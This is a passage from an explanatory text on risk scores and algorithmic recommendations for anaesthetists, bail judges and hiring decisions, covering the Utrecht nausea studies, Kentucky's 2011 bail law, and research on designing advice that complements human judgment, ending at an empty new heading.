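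The effect of extra staff is the hardest to separate from the effect of the prediction. A hospital could find out what the score contributes to a system like the Advance Alert Monitor by randomising wards to four arrangements: usual care, the score alone, visits from an extra nurse who chooses patients without the score, and visits from an extra nurse who uses it. If the nurse did equally well with and without the score, the hospital should spend its money on nurses rather than predictions. None of the studies in the table made this comparison. None of them gave clinicians the same score for the same kind of patient with and without advice either, but a useful pair of Dutch studies of nausea after surgery did.

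## What changes when a recommendation is added to the score

In the Dutch studies, researchers at University Medical Center Utrecht gave anaesthetists a risk score alone, and a few years later gave the same department the score with advice on treatment. The closest equivalent in the courts is Kentucky, where judges had risk levels before the legislature attached a recommendation to them. Decisions changed in both places when recommendations were added, but other things changed too.

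### A risk of nausea on the screen

Many patients feel sick after a general anaesthetic, and several drugs help to prevent it. The Utrecht score estimates a patient's chance of nausea or vomiting in the first 24 hours after surgery. It uses seven facts, with weights that *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* sets out:

| Fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.12 |
| Each year of age | −0.017 |
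| Woman | +0.36 |
| Current smoker | −0.50 |
| Earlier nausea after surgery, or motion sickness | +0.60 |
| Abdominal or middle ear surgery | +0.48 |
| Inhaled anaesthetic | +0.35 |
| Going home the same day | −1.16 |

The total, z, converts to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A 40-year-old non-smoking woman who gets travel sick and stays overnight after abdominal surgery under an inhaled anaesthetic has a total of 1.23, which means a 77% risk. A 60-year-old male smoker having a small day operation under an intravenous anaesthetic has a total of −2.56, which means a 7% risk. The score's AUC is 0.68, similar to those of the court tools.

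Between March 2006 and December 2007, the researchers randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated about 12,000 patients. One group saw each patient's risk on the screen throughout the operation, with no recommendation about how many preventive drugs to give. The other group worked as usual. The researchers excluded anaesthetists with very few patients from the main analysis, which left 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients.

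This study was close to a pure test of a prediction-only score, because nobody told the anaesthetists who saw the risks how much of the drugs to give at any particular level of risk. They did, however, attend teaching sessions about the score and the drugs, and after a year they received an email about their own patients' nausea rates.

They could use three drugs and could also choose an intravenous anaesthetic, which causes less nausea than an inhaled one. The table shows how many of these four measures patients received on average, and how many patients felt sick:

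| Patients, by predicted risk | Measures, risk hidden | Measures, risk shown | Nausea, risk hidden | Nausea, risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| Higher half | 0.81 | 1.06 | 56% | 54% |
| Highest tenth | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

Anaesthetists who saw patients' predicted risks gave more drugs to high-risk patients and slightly fewer to those at lowest risk, as the score's designers had hoped. The change in prescribing was smaller than the trial's headline rate ratio of 2.0 suggests. That ratio comes from a statistical model in which the effect depends on the patient's risk, so it doesn't mean that patients received twice as many drugs.

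Nausea hardly changed (odds ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.10). The researchers had not expected this, because earlier trials had shown that the drugs work.

The result is less surprising given how little the prescribing changed. In planning the trial, the researchers assumed that each measure prevents about a quarter of cases. On that assumption, the changes in prescribing should have lowered the nausea rate by only about 2 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error. The trial was large enough to detect a fall of 10 points. The anaesthetists therefore didn't act on the score enough to produce a visible benefit, and the result doesn't show that acting on it was useless.

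Anaesthetists had less to learn from the score than its designers may have hoped, because even those who couldn't see the predicted risks gave the highest-risk patients about four times as many preventive measures as the lowest-risk patients. Those who could see the risks mostly stopped at two measures, even for patients who might have needed three or four.

In interviews and a survey, the anaesthetists said using a bare probability took a lot of mental effort. They usually made these decisions by intuition, in a busy operating theatre, where nausea was rarely their main concern. They also had to weigh the number against factors not included in the score, such as whether the patient would need opioids afterwards. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* suggests that probabilities alone may work better where doctors already think in probabilities.

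### The same score with advice

The disappointing result led the team to add a recommendation to the score and try again. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compared patients treated before and after the change, 1,483 in all, who stayed in hospital after planned surgery. Anaesthetists worked as usual until the change, when the screen began showing each patient's risk and a treatment recommendation for that level of risk, based largely on international guidelines.

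With the recommendation, anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more drugs. With the score alone, the increase had been that large only for the riskiest tenth of patients. This time nausea also fell, with an odds ratio of 0.60 (margin of error 0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) for high-risk patients. If 45% of patients would otherwise have felt sick, an odds ratio of 0.60 would lower that to 33%.

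That is more than the extra drugs should have achieved. If one drug prevents a quarter of cases, an extra half a drug per patient prevents about an eighth, which would lower 45% to about 39%. An effect that small is within the margin of error. But the size of the estimate is a reason to suspect that chance, or some other change in the hospital, made the recommendation look more effective than it was.

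This second study was a non-randomised before-and-after comparison, and the earlier trial may have affected its result. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study, 34 had taken part in the trial and received its results. They had learned that giving slightly more drugs made no visible difference, and some may have decided in response to give a lot more.

The researchers argue that the recommendation was probably the cause, because both the prescribing and the benefit changed most for high-risk patients. This pattern is evidence against a general improvement in care as the cause, since that should have helped everyone. It is weaker evidence against the influence of the trial's results, because a doctor who had read them would also have concentrated on high-risk patients.

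The patients also differed, as the randomised trial included many people who went home the same day and whose lower risk left less nausea to prevent. A better comparison would randomly assign anaesthetists working in the same months to see either the score alone or the score with advice. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* says there is hardly any evidence for the common belief that advice works better than probabilities, and presents the Utrecht studies as the first comparison of the two formats in a single setting. The studies make it fairly likely that the advice increased prescribing, but give a poor estimate of how much it reduced nausea.

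The researchers suggest that a hospital aiming to eliminate nausea should start recommending drugs at a lower predicted risk and accept that more patients will take them.

### Kentucky's judges before and after June 2011

In Kentucky, a court officer interviewed each arrested person, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge usually decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge whether the person's risk was low, moderate or high, but didn't give the number of points.

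The score came from twelve yes-or-no questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces them with their points. Another pending case was worth 7 of the 24 points, enough by itself to put someone in the moderate group. Lacking a verified local address of at least a year added 2 points, as did a history of drug or alcohol abuse.

The law that took effect on 8 June 2011 did not change these points. It set a recommendation of release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk, and none for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

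Albright used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, a period when the scoring formula stayed the same. It leaves out offences for which the new law required police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest, because that requirement would have altered the mix of people judges saw.

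Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants before and after the law, a design economists call difference-in-differences. If something else had made judges more lenient in June 2011, such as overcrowded jails, it should have affected high-risk defendants as well, but their release rate barely changed. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, with increases at every score from 0 to 13.

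Judges still required money or detained people outright in about half of the cases where the law advised against it. The study's design depends on the two groups having followed similar trends before the law. Albright finds no evidence that their trends differed, but had less than three months of earlier data to check because Kentucky had changed its scoring formula in March.

The other design includes only defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points was rated moderate risk and recommended for release, while someone with 14 points was rated high risk and received no recommendation. After the law, judges granted release without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often to people with 13 points than to people with 14.

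The recommendation accounts for only part of that gap. The judge also heard the word "moderate" instead of "high", and people with 14 points were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges released 16% of people with 14 points without money bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

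### Judges who hadn't been using the score

The law also began requiring officers to mention the risk level, which could distort these results. If some judges were hearing the levels for the first time, part of the apparent effect of the recommendation would come from the prediction.

Albright estimated how often judges used the risk levels before the law by comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk. Defendants with 5 and 6 points had different labels, but the same recommendation after the law and none before it. Being labeled "low" instead of "moderate" raised the rate of release without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 percentage points after it. If the label affected every judge who heard it equally, judges must have been using the levels in 7.9 ÷ 9.9, or 80%, of cases before the law.

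The other 20% of cases therefore gained both a label and a recommendation. Let L be the effect, in percentage points, of hearing "moderate" instead of "high". Then

effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

The label's effect, L, is at most 8.1 points. Before the law, the 6.5-point gap between scores of 13 and 14 already included that effect in 80% of cases, so 0.8 × L is at most 6.5. The recommendation's own effect therefore lies between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40% over the 16% starting rate.

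This range is less certain than it looks because it leaves out random error in the estimates behind it. The 80% figure is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, one based on less than three months of cases. If judges had been using the levels in only half of cases, the same formula would give a range that includes zero effect from the recommendation.

A separate check suggests that the recommendation had some effect. Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, about 7% of cases. Judges would hardly need a label to see that these people were low-risk, yet their rate of release without money bail rose from 66% by about 15 percentage points after the law.

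The same figures show that a label alone can strongly affect decisions. A person with 5 points has nearly the same record as a person with 6, yet labeling the risk "low" instead of "moderate" changed the judge's decision in 8 to 10 of every 100 cases. In percentage points, this effect was larger than that of the recommendation at the higher cut-off.

### New beliefs or less blame

A recommendation could change a judge's decision by changing the judge's estimate of the risk. Albright argues that this can't explain much in Kentucky, because the recommendation followed automatically from a risk level that most judges already knew.

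Albright's preferred explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may hold the judge responsible, but if the law recommended the release, some of the blame goes to the legislature. Suppose a judge rates the harm to themselves from blame for a bad release at 100 and from setting bail at 15. For a defendant with a 20% risk, release has an expected harm of 20, so the judge sets bail. If the recommendation reduces the harm from blame to 60, the expected harm of release falls to 12 and the judge releases the defendant. The cut-off for setting bail has moved from 15% to 25%, though the judge still estimates the risk at 20%.

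The data fit this explanation better than one based only on predictions, particularly for people who were obviously low-risk. But new beliefs could still have played some part. Judges heard "moderate", not a probability, and may not have known how often moderate-risk people miss court or get arrested. Even a judge who had heard the label many times could infer from a law recommending their release that they don't do either very often.

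Other explanations involve neither beliefs nor blame. A judge might follow the recommendation out of respect for the law, thinking that elected legislators have the right to decide how much risk the public should bear. A busy judge might follow it because overriding it means giving a reason, even a short one. All of these explanations would produce the same rise in releases, so we can't tell them apart from the court records. Albright also uses a broader description, that algorithms can work "through preferences as well as predictions". The evidence supports this description better than it supports blame in particular.

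An experiment could separate some of these explanations. If judges saw a recommendation that the public would never learn about, following it would not protect them from blame. Asking them to estimate the risk before and after seeing the recommendation would show whether their beliefs changed.

The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Part of the criticism was that the bail didn't fit the man's risk assessment. A school therapist asked how anyone could let a person go after a tool that predicts self-harm had rated them high-risk.

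A prediction-only score can also affect blame, since the Milwaukee and school examples involve a risk assessment and not necessarily an explicit recommendation. If a person with a high score on file is released and something goes wrong, the release looks reckless, even though the score came with no recommendation against release. This could make judges and doctors more cautious than their own view of the risk would justify.

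A score can protect a judge from blame only if people trust it. Esthappan points out that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that damage their legitimacy, and with it that of the officials who use them. A judge who blames a discredited tool for a bad release may look worse than one who decided independently.

### How long the effect lasted, and for whom

In Kentucky, releases without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020). "Judges were going back to their prior ways", Stevenson said. Ashley Spalding of the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy also said judges often disregarded the tool.

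Albright's estimate of 30 to 40% comes from data that end in June 2013, so it describes roughly the first two years. Expecting an effect of that size to last would be a mistake. The comparison with 2016 is imperfect, however, because Kentucky stopped using this version of the risk score in mid-2013. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* adds that later changes in the law gave judges more leeway to ignore recommendations, and that nobody oversaw how they used the tool.

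If that is right, the decline could support the blame explanation, since a recommendation that judges can freely ignore protects them less from blame. Judges could equally have returned to their old habits. Virginia's judges also appeared to use their sentencing scores less over the years, so such declines may be common.

Judges also applied the Kentucky recommendation unevenly. Criminal Legal News describes a 2019 study which found that judges were more likely to reject a recommendation of release for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones. Judges tended to treat white moderate-risk defendants as low-risk.

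The law gave Black and white defendants with the same risk level the same recommendation, but white defendants benefited from it more. Suppose judges had released 30% of each group without money bail, and then followed the new recommendation for another 20 white defendants in every 100 but only 12 Black defendants. This would create a gap of 8 percentage points. The judges also heard about the charge and the arrest, so the pattern alone doesn't prove prejudice. But a recommendation can widen a racial gap even if the rule behind it ignores race.

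In Kentucky, the recommendation was apparently not clear or binding enough to make judges treat the two groups alike, though one might expect clear advice to leave a judge less room for interpretation than a label such as "moderate" does.

### When the recommendation is wrong

Recommendations can also make decisions harsher. Albright describes David Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that decides whether to detain people facing deportation. After ICE's risk tool stopped recommending release, the agency's release rate fell by 50%, even though officers still made the final decisions.

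That is a large effect, similar to Kentucky's but in the opposite direction. But ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time as its recommendations, so some of the fall may have come from officers seeing different risk levels. The case is better evidence of the effect of redesigning a tool than of the effect of recommendations alone.

Arithmetic mistakes provide a cleaner test. Sentencing guidelines recommend a sentence based on the offence and the person's criminal record, and officials sometimes add up the points incorrectly. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that compared such cases with similar ones. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences judges gave, even though the judges had the facts of the case.

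Companies that sell these tools sometimes play down this influence. In 2019, Obermeyer and co-authors found racial bias in an algorithm that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The company behind it replied that its recommendation was only one of many pieces of information doctors were meant to consider. Albright responds that Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information, and the recommendation still changed their decisions. Doctors may behave differently from judges, but the company's argument offers little reassurance without evidence that doctors correct the tool's mistakes.

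The value of a recommendation depends on the decisions it changes. Suppose it changes 15 decisions in every 100, improving 10 and making 5 worse. If all errors are equally bad, that is a net gain of 5. If the score alone changed only 3 decisions, with the same proportion of improvements, the net gain would be 1. If two-thirds of the changes were for the worse in both cases, the recommendation would produce a net loss of 5 and the score a net loss of 1.

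A tool that is usually right can still do harm if people follow its mistakes in cases they would otherwise have got right, as the nurses shown misleading predictions did. In Utrecht, the score didn't include a patient's risk of an irregular heartbeat or high blood sugar, which some anti-nausea drugs can cause. An anaesthetist who saw a 70% risk of nausea could weigh it against those dangers, but one who automatically followed a recommendation to treat would give the drug without considering them.

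The direction of the advice also matters. McKay points out that judges are already under some pressure to be harsh because only their lenient mistakes are visible. A recommendation to release someone offsets some of that pressure, while a recommendation to detain adds to it, because a judge who releases someone against advice and turns out to be wrong has no excuse. Kentucky's law only recommended leniency, so its results can't show how strongly judges would respond to advice to be harsh.

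Albright argues that recommendations are most useful where the people making decisions have different incentives from the public. That was arguably true of Kentucky's judges, who had little to lose by setting bail too often. But a legislature that wanted more people in jail could also use recommendations to influence judges, so whoever writes them should be chosen carefully. Designers can also limit the damage from bad advice by withholding a recommendation when the judge or clinician is likely to decide better without one.

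## How to design recommendations for the person who receives them

A tool that makes the decision itself should choose whatever works best on average for people with the same recorded facts. But a tool that advises a judge or doctor changes only some of their decisions, so its value depends on which ones it changes. The rule that would work best if it made every decision can therefore be poor advice.

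McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, turn this idea into a method for choosing recommendations. In the November 2026 version of their model, a tool can recommend one action, recommend the other, or give no recommendation. For each case, there is a decision that the person would make under each of these three options. With two possible decisions, that makes eight patterns, which fall into four types:

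| Type of response | Advice to release | No advice | Advice to set bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Own decision | Own decision | Own decision |
| Comply | Release | Own decision | Bail |
| Defy | Bail | Own decision | Release |
| Change | Opposite of own decision | Own decision | Opposite of own decision |

McLaughlin and Spiess then assume that a recommendation can only move people towards the decision it recommends, which rules out the last two types. A recommendation to release can change a judge's decision from bail to release, but never from release to bail. This seems reasonable for most judges, though it would fail for one who distrusted a tool so much that its advice to release became a reason to set bail. Under this assumption, a designer needs to know only what the decision-maker would do in a case without a recommendation and whether they would follow one.

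### Why the best decision rule can be bad advice

A made-up example shows how the two goals differ. A judge decides whether to release or detain 200 defendants, and both kinds of error are equally bad. The defendants fall into two groups of 100, and everyone in a group has the same record. In Group 1, 30 people would miss court if released, and in Group 2, 10 would. Most people in each group would come to court, so a tool that uses only the records should recommend releasing everyone.

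In Group 1 the judge has good private information. He detains 35 people, 25 of whom would have missed court. In Group 2 he reacts to things that don't matter, such as a missing telephone number, and detains 35 people, 5 of whom would have missed court. Suppose that when the tool recommends release, he changes his mind about 60% of the people he would have detained, whether or not he was right about them.

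| Errors | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Tool alone, releasing everyone | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Judge with advice in both groups | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Judge with advice in Group 2 only | 15 | 20 | 35 |

Advice on every case improves the judge's decisions, but they are still worse than the tool's alone. If he gets advice only on Group 2 cases, his decisions are better than the tool's. In Group 1, a recommendation to release changes 21 decisions, 15 of them for the worse.

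McLaughlin and Spiess split the performance of any such rule into two parts. The first is the performance if the person followed every recommendation and otherwise decided as usual. The second is the effect of departures from that pattern. When the judge gets advice in both groups, the first part is 40 errors, and his departures add 4. When he gets advice only in Group 2, the first part is 25 errors, and his departures add 10.

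Designers usually work on the first part because they can estimate it from past cases with known outcomes. The second part depends on how people respond to a rule that nobody has used yet. Departing from the advice can also help. In Group 1, the judge prevents 6 errors by doing so.

### A hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested these ideas in an online experiment with 1,083 people, who each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants. The task was neither judicial nor clinical. Every applicant was either good or bad, and subjects could earn a $2 bonus if their decision on one randomly chosen applicant was correct.

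The subject knew which role the applicant wanted, and the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The role and the personality type were equally informative, and a perfect reasoner with only one of them would have been right 76% of the time.

The researchers randomly assigned each subject to one of four algorithms or to no advice. The "predictive" algorithm recommended whatever was right for most applicants of a given type. The "complementary" algorithm recommended whatever was right for most non-engineers of that type, because subjects already knew to hire the engineers. The other two were "triage" versions that also gave no advice on types B and C.

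| Algorithm | Advice to hire | Advice not to hire | Correct if subjects had followed all advice | Correct in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | 76% | 76.2% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | 72% | 81.6% |
| Triage | D, E | A | 75% | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | D | A, E | 71% | 80.1% |

The figures for following all advice come from the mix of applicants and, for types B and C under triage, from the decisions of the group without advice. Following all of the complementary algorithm's advice would have been less accurate than following all of the predictive algorithm's, but subjects made more accurate decisions when they received the complementary advice. Type E applicants were mostly good, but only because the group included engineers. The complementary algorithm recommended rejecting all of them, and subjects mostly knew to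 overrule it for the engineers. Departures from its advice raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points, while departures from the predictive algorithm's advice made almost no difference.

Subjects with the complementary algorithm or either triage version did better than both people alone and the best algorithm alone. They still fell well short of what was possible. A perfect reasoner using the complementary triage advice would have got 24 of the 25 decisions right. That design was the most demanding, which may be why subjects did no better with it than with the simpler complementary version.

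The conditions were unusually favourable, because subjects had a chart showing how role and personality determined quality and a list of which types received which recommendation. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received advice got at least one question about their own algorithm wrong. The results were stronger among those who understood their algorithm, and mostly not significant among those who didn't. A judge has no such chart, and the designer of a court tool would first have to find out what judges know that the tool doesn't.

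### When a score feels like a recommendation

Nobody in the hiring experiment got into trouble for ignoring the algorithm, but a judge might, as the Kentucky evidence on blame suggested. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, an earlier theoretical paper by McLaughlin and Spiess, models a person who suffers an additional loss when they go against a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. The loss could come from an audit or a malpractice claim. It could also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may measure both against the recommended action.

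Let a be the cost of detaining someone unnecessarily, b the cost of a release that goes wrong, and d the additional loss if the judge made that release against advice. Without a recommendation, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above

a / (a + b)

After a recommendation to detain, the cut-off falls to

a / (a + b + d)

If a and b are 1 and d is 2, the cut-off falls from 50% to 25%. The judge will then detain a defendant whose risk he estimates at 35%, even though his own values favor release. His private information has less influence on his decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none.

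If people follow a recommendation too readily, one remedy is to give it less often. Another is to add a neutral option for cases where the tool is unsure. With that option, there is always a rule for choosing what to recommend that does at least as well as both the person alone and the tool alone, provided that the neutral message doesn't pressure the person.

The same problem can arise with a prediction-only score, because the person who receives it may read a high number as a recommendation to act. In one of the paper's examples, the judge and the tool each have a signal that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant's true risk is the average of the two. The tool converts its signal into a score between 25% and 75%. With the costs above, a judge who treats any score over 50% as a recommendation to detain will detain every defendant with such a score, whatever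 the judge's own signal is.

Now suppose the court withholds scores between 45% and 55%, which cover a fifth of cases. The judge assumes that a missing score is about 50% and relies on his own signal. This loses little information, because the hidden scores are close together, and it frees him from the pressure in cases that his own signal should decide. With the values assumed here, withholding these scores removes nearly half of the avoidable loss. Withholding every score would double that loss, because the high and low scores are informative.

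Withholding the middle of the range makes a score coarser. A court could do something similar by merging the PSA's six levels into fewer categories, but where it set the boundaries would matter. In Kentucky, the label "low" instead of "moderate" changed decisions about people with nearly identical records. In this model, coarser categories help only if the middle one doesn't suggest an action. Two categories, "low" and "high", would discard information and still leave every defendant with an implied recommendation.

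To set the limits of the hidden range, a court would need to know how strongly its judges react to each score and how good their own information is. The design would stop working if judges came to see a missing score as a bad sign. The argument is theoretical, so it provides no evidence about how real judges or doctors would respond.

The model also assumes that the judge and the public want the same thing. If judges are already too harsh, pressure from a recommendation to release could improve their decisions. The model leaves out the effort of turning a probability into an action, which the Utrecht anaesthetists found hard. It implies that adding explicit advice to a full score can only distort decisions, which is too strong a conclusion for a doctor who doesn't know what to do with the number.

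### Advice only when the person seems to need it

A tool could also withhold advice when the person is already doing well on the case at hand. Noti and Chen (2022) built such a system in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. In data from an earlier experiment, they had found that 36% of people's first estimates of a defendant's risk were closer to the truth than the algorithm's, and that showing people the algorithm's estimate made about a third of those worse.

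In Noti and Chen's system, a person first estimates the risk that a defendant will break the terms of release. A second model then predicts whether the algorithm's estimate is closer to the truth than the person's. If so, the person sees the algorithm's estimate and can revise their own. Otherwise, the person's estimate stands. Noti and Chen trained the second model on 6,250 estimates made by 250 people in a previous study.

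They tested the system on 1,096 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person estimated the risk of 50 real defendants whose outcomes were known. The score below is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better:

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after their own first estimate | 0.770 |
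| When the second model predicted it would help | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 |

People did better with selective advice, which showed them the algorithm's estimate in only 37% of cases, than with constant advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly better than people with selective advice. Those people did slightly better than the algorithm on a measure that uses the plain error instead of its square. The last row is a ceiling that no real system could reach, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

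Selective advice reduced false alarms but increased missed violations. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms. By that standard, people with selective advice wrongly predicted a violation for 23% of the defendants who committed none, compared with 38% under constant advice. They missed 51% of the defendants who did break the terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. About a third of the defendants broke the terms, so selective advice is better unless a missed violation is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

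People also seemed to give advice more weight when it was rare. Among those who received advice at random, people who happened to get it less often followed it more closely. Another drawback of constant advice was that people began to imitate the algorithm. The algorithm never estimated anyone's risk as zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped estimating zero too, although their estimates of zero had been more accurate than their others. People who received selective advice kept estimating zero about as often as people who received none.

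A system that tailors recommendations to the person who receives them needs a record of people's unaided estimates in cases with known outcomes. A court would struggle to collect this record because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). Noti and Chen avoided this problem by using only defendants whom courts had released. Judges would also have to write down an estimate before seeing the score, in hearings that may last only minutes.

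The second model could fail if people changed how they made their first estimates. A judge who expected the system to catch mistakes might enter the first number that came to mind. But in the experiment, people's first estimates improved relative to the algorithm's, so the system gave less advice. Noti and Chen tested lay people, and they acknowledge that their approach still needs testing on experts such as judges and clinicians.

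### Showing facts instead of a score

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, suggest that a tool pick out a few facts from the file and leave the prediction to the person. The facts are correct even if the algorithm chose them badly, and the person can combine them with private information. This might also reduce double counting, because the person can see which facts the tool used.

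Readers learn more when the facts they see are chosen separately for each case. Suppose a file has 200 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of 10% of people, and there is room to show 10. Showing the same 10 facts about everyone reduces the reader's error about the whole file by 5%. About 20 of the facts are true of a typical person, and showing 10 of those reduces the error by 45%, because the reader would have guessed that they were false.

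That calculation assumes a reader who fills in the missing facts with averages, whom Guo and Spiess call naive. A sophisticated reader also learns from what the tool left out. For example, a doctor who knows that the tool highlights the most unusual test results can infer that the others were fairly ordinary. Guo and Spiess show that highlights designed for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, and that the best design for sophisticated readers can be too hard to compute. They recommend designing for the naive reader. If readers later become more sophisticated, they should do at least as well.

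Guo and Spiess simulated a naive home buyer using survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. Highlighting up to ten facts chosen for each home did much better than highlighting the same facts for every home, and cut the buyer's loss by more than half. It also did better than revealing all 43 facts other than the price.

This last result would be hard to reproduce in a court or hospital. The simulated algorithm used each home's actual value to select the facts that would make the buyer's beliefs most accurate, including beliefs about that value. No one knows in advance whether a defendant will come to court, so a bail tool can't select facts this way. It would need good data on how facts relate to outcomes, and some information about what judges assume about facts they aren't shown.

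No people took part in the simulation. The nurses' experiment described earlier is a loosely related test. Researchers added notes highlighting vital signs to a predicted risk, and the notes made no significant difference. Guo and Spiess, however, want facts to replace the prediction.

### Learning what to recommend from past decisions

A designer who doesn't know how people will respond to advice can still learn from their past mistakes. In the example with two groups, 10 of the judge's 35 detentions in Group 1 were mistakes. Advice to release can correct those 10 but can reverse the 25 correct ones, so it helps only if the judge is more than 2.5 times (25 ÷ 10) as likely to follow advice when he is wrong as when he is right. In Group 2, where 30 detentions were mistakes and 5 were correct, this ratio only has to exceed one sixth.

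McLaughlin and Spiess base a general rule on this ratio. A cautious designer might assume a ratio of 1, meaning the judge is no better than chance at choosing which advice to follow, and so give advice only in Group 2. A designer who trusted the judge to reject bad advice would give advice more often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, for any assumed ratio, their rule gives the best guaranteed result, as long as having the tool doesn't make people's own decisions worse.

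When they applied this to the hiring data, using only the decisions subjects made without advice, the result depended heavily on the assumed ratio. A very low ratio led to advice on type D alone, a medium ratio to the predictive algorithm, and a high ratio to the complementary algorithm. Past decisions alone couldn't have shown which of these would work best. The method also requires knowing how every case would have turned out under either decision, which is rarely possible in court.

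The alternative is to randomly assign people to different recommendation rules and see what they decide. For each type of applicant, McLaughlin and Spiess picked the recommendation that had produced the most correct decisions in any arm of the experiment. The resulting rule was to recommend rejecting type A, give no advice on B and C, and recommend hiring D and E.

This patchwork is identical to the triage algorithm, which subjects had already used. They were right 78.8% of the time with it, compared with 81.6% in the best arm. The gap is more than twice its standard error, so it probably isn't chance. The patchwork would have done at least as well as the best arm if people responded to a recommendation in the same way regardless of the rest of the rule. But subjects could see which types received each recommendation, and "hire" meant something different under each algorithm. A designer who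 combines the best pieces of several rules should therefore test the complete rule before relying on it.

### When Dane County's judge should have used the PSA

The Dane County trial lets researchers try similar methods on a real judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for simple rules for when to show the judge the PSA. The best rule they found, which was to show it only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores, would have prevented only about 19 errors in the 1,891 cases.

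The researchers also asked when the judge should simply have followed the recommendation. Selective labels make this harder to answer, so they looked for cases where following the recommendation would reduce errors even if the unknown outcomes were as unfavourable as possible to the recommendation. Again, only defendants with the flag and fairly high scores met this test. The guaranteed gain was 0.4 percentage points, or about 8 cases.

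Both gains are small compared with the trial's margin of error, and choosing the rule that performs best in the data tends to overstate its benefit. The rule for showing the PSA could also change how the judge reads it. During the trial, chance determined which cases came with a PSA report, so the judge could infer nothing about a defendant from the presence of a report. Under the new rule, only the defendants with the worst scores would have one. The judge might then start setting bail as soon as he saw a report, and the trial's results would no longer predict his decisions.

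Another option is to change the recommendation. The trial is less helpful here because it randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation but not what the recommendation was. The county's rule recommended cash bail for everyone who scored 5 for new arrest, so the judge never saw a 5 with a recommendation of a signature bond.

In their work on safe policy learning, Ben-Michael and colleagues extrapolate cautiously. They work out every result consistent with the data and some stated assumptions, then choose the rule that does best in the worst case. They depart from the existing rule only if the change looks safe even in that case.

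Suppose 25% of defendants at level 4 are arrested again when the recommendation is a signature bond, and 28% of those at level 5 are arrested again when it is bail. The researchers might assume that, under the same recommendation, the rate at level 5 is between 0 and 10 percentage points higher than at level 4. Recommending a signature bond at level 5 would then lead to a rate between 25% and 35%, which is at most 7 more arrests per 100 defendants than under the bail recommendation. If the judge would also set bail at least 14 fewer times per 100 defendants, the change is safe for anyone who thinks setting bail is at least half as bad as a new arrest.

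For the PSA's violence flag, the method showed that the tool could safely flag fewer people if the harm of a new violent arrest was given a low enough weight. When that weight was high, the method kept the existing points. It also kept the county's recommendation rule, because the data were too noisy to support any change with reasonable confidence.

The data came from a professional judge who never worked under any of the new rules. If the county recommended bail less often, the judge might take the remaining bail recommendations more seriously. Outcomes could then change even for defendants whose own recommendation stayed the same, which the extrapolation wouldn't predict. The method kept the county's rule, but that isn't evidence that the rule was good, because the method keeps the existing rule until the data clearly support a different one.

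## How using a score changes the outcomes it predicts

Developers build a score from records of what happened to people under past decisions. Doctors treated many of the patients in those records, so a low predicted risk can mean that a patient is in little danger, or that similar patients usually get good care. When a hospital acts on the score, the outcomes change again, so the score's measured accuracy can rise while patients do worse, or fall while they do better.

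### Scores learned from treated patients

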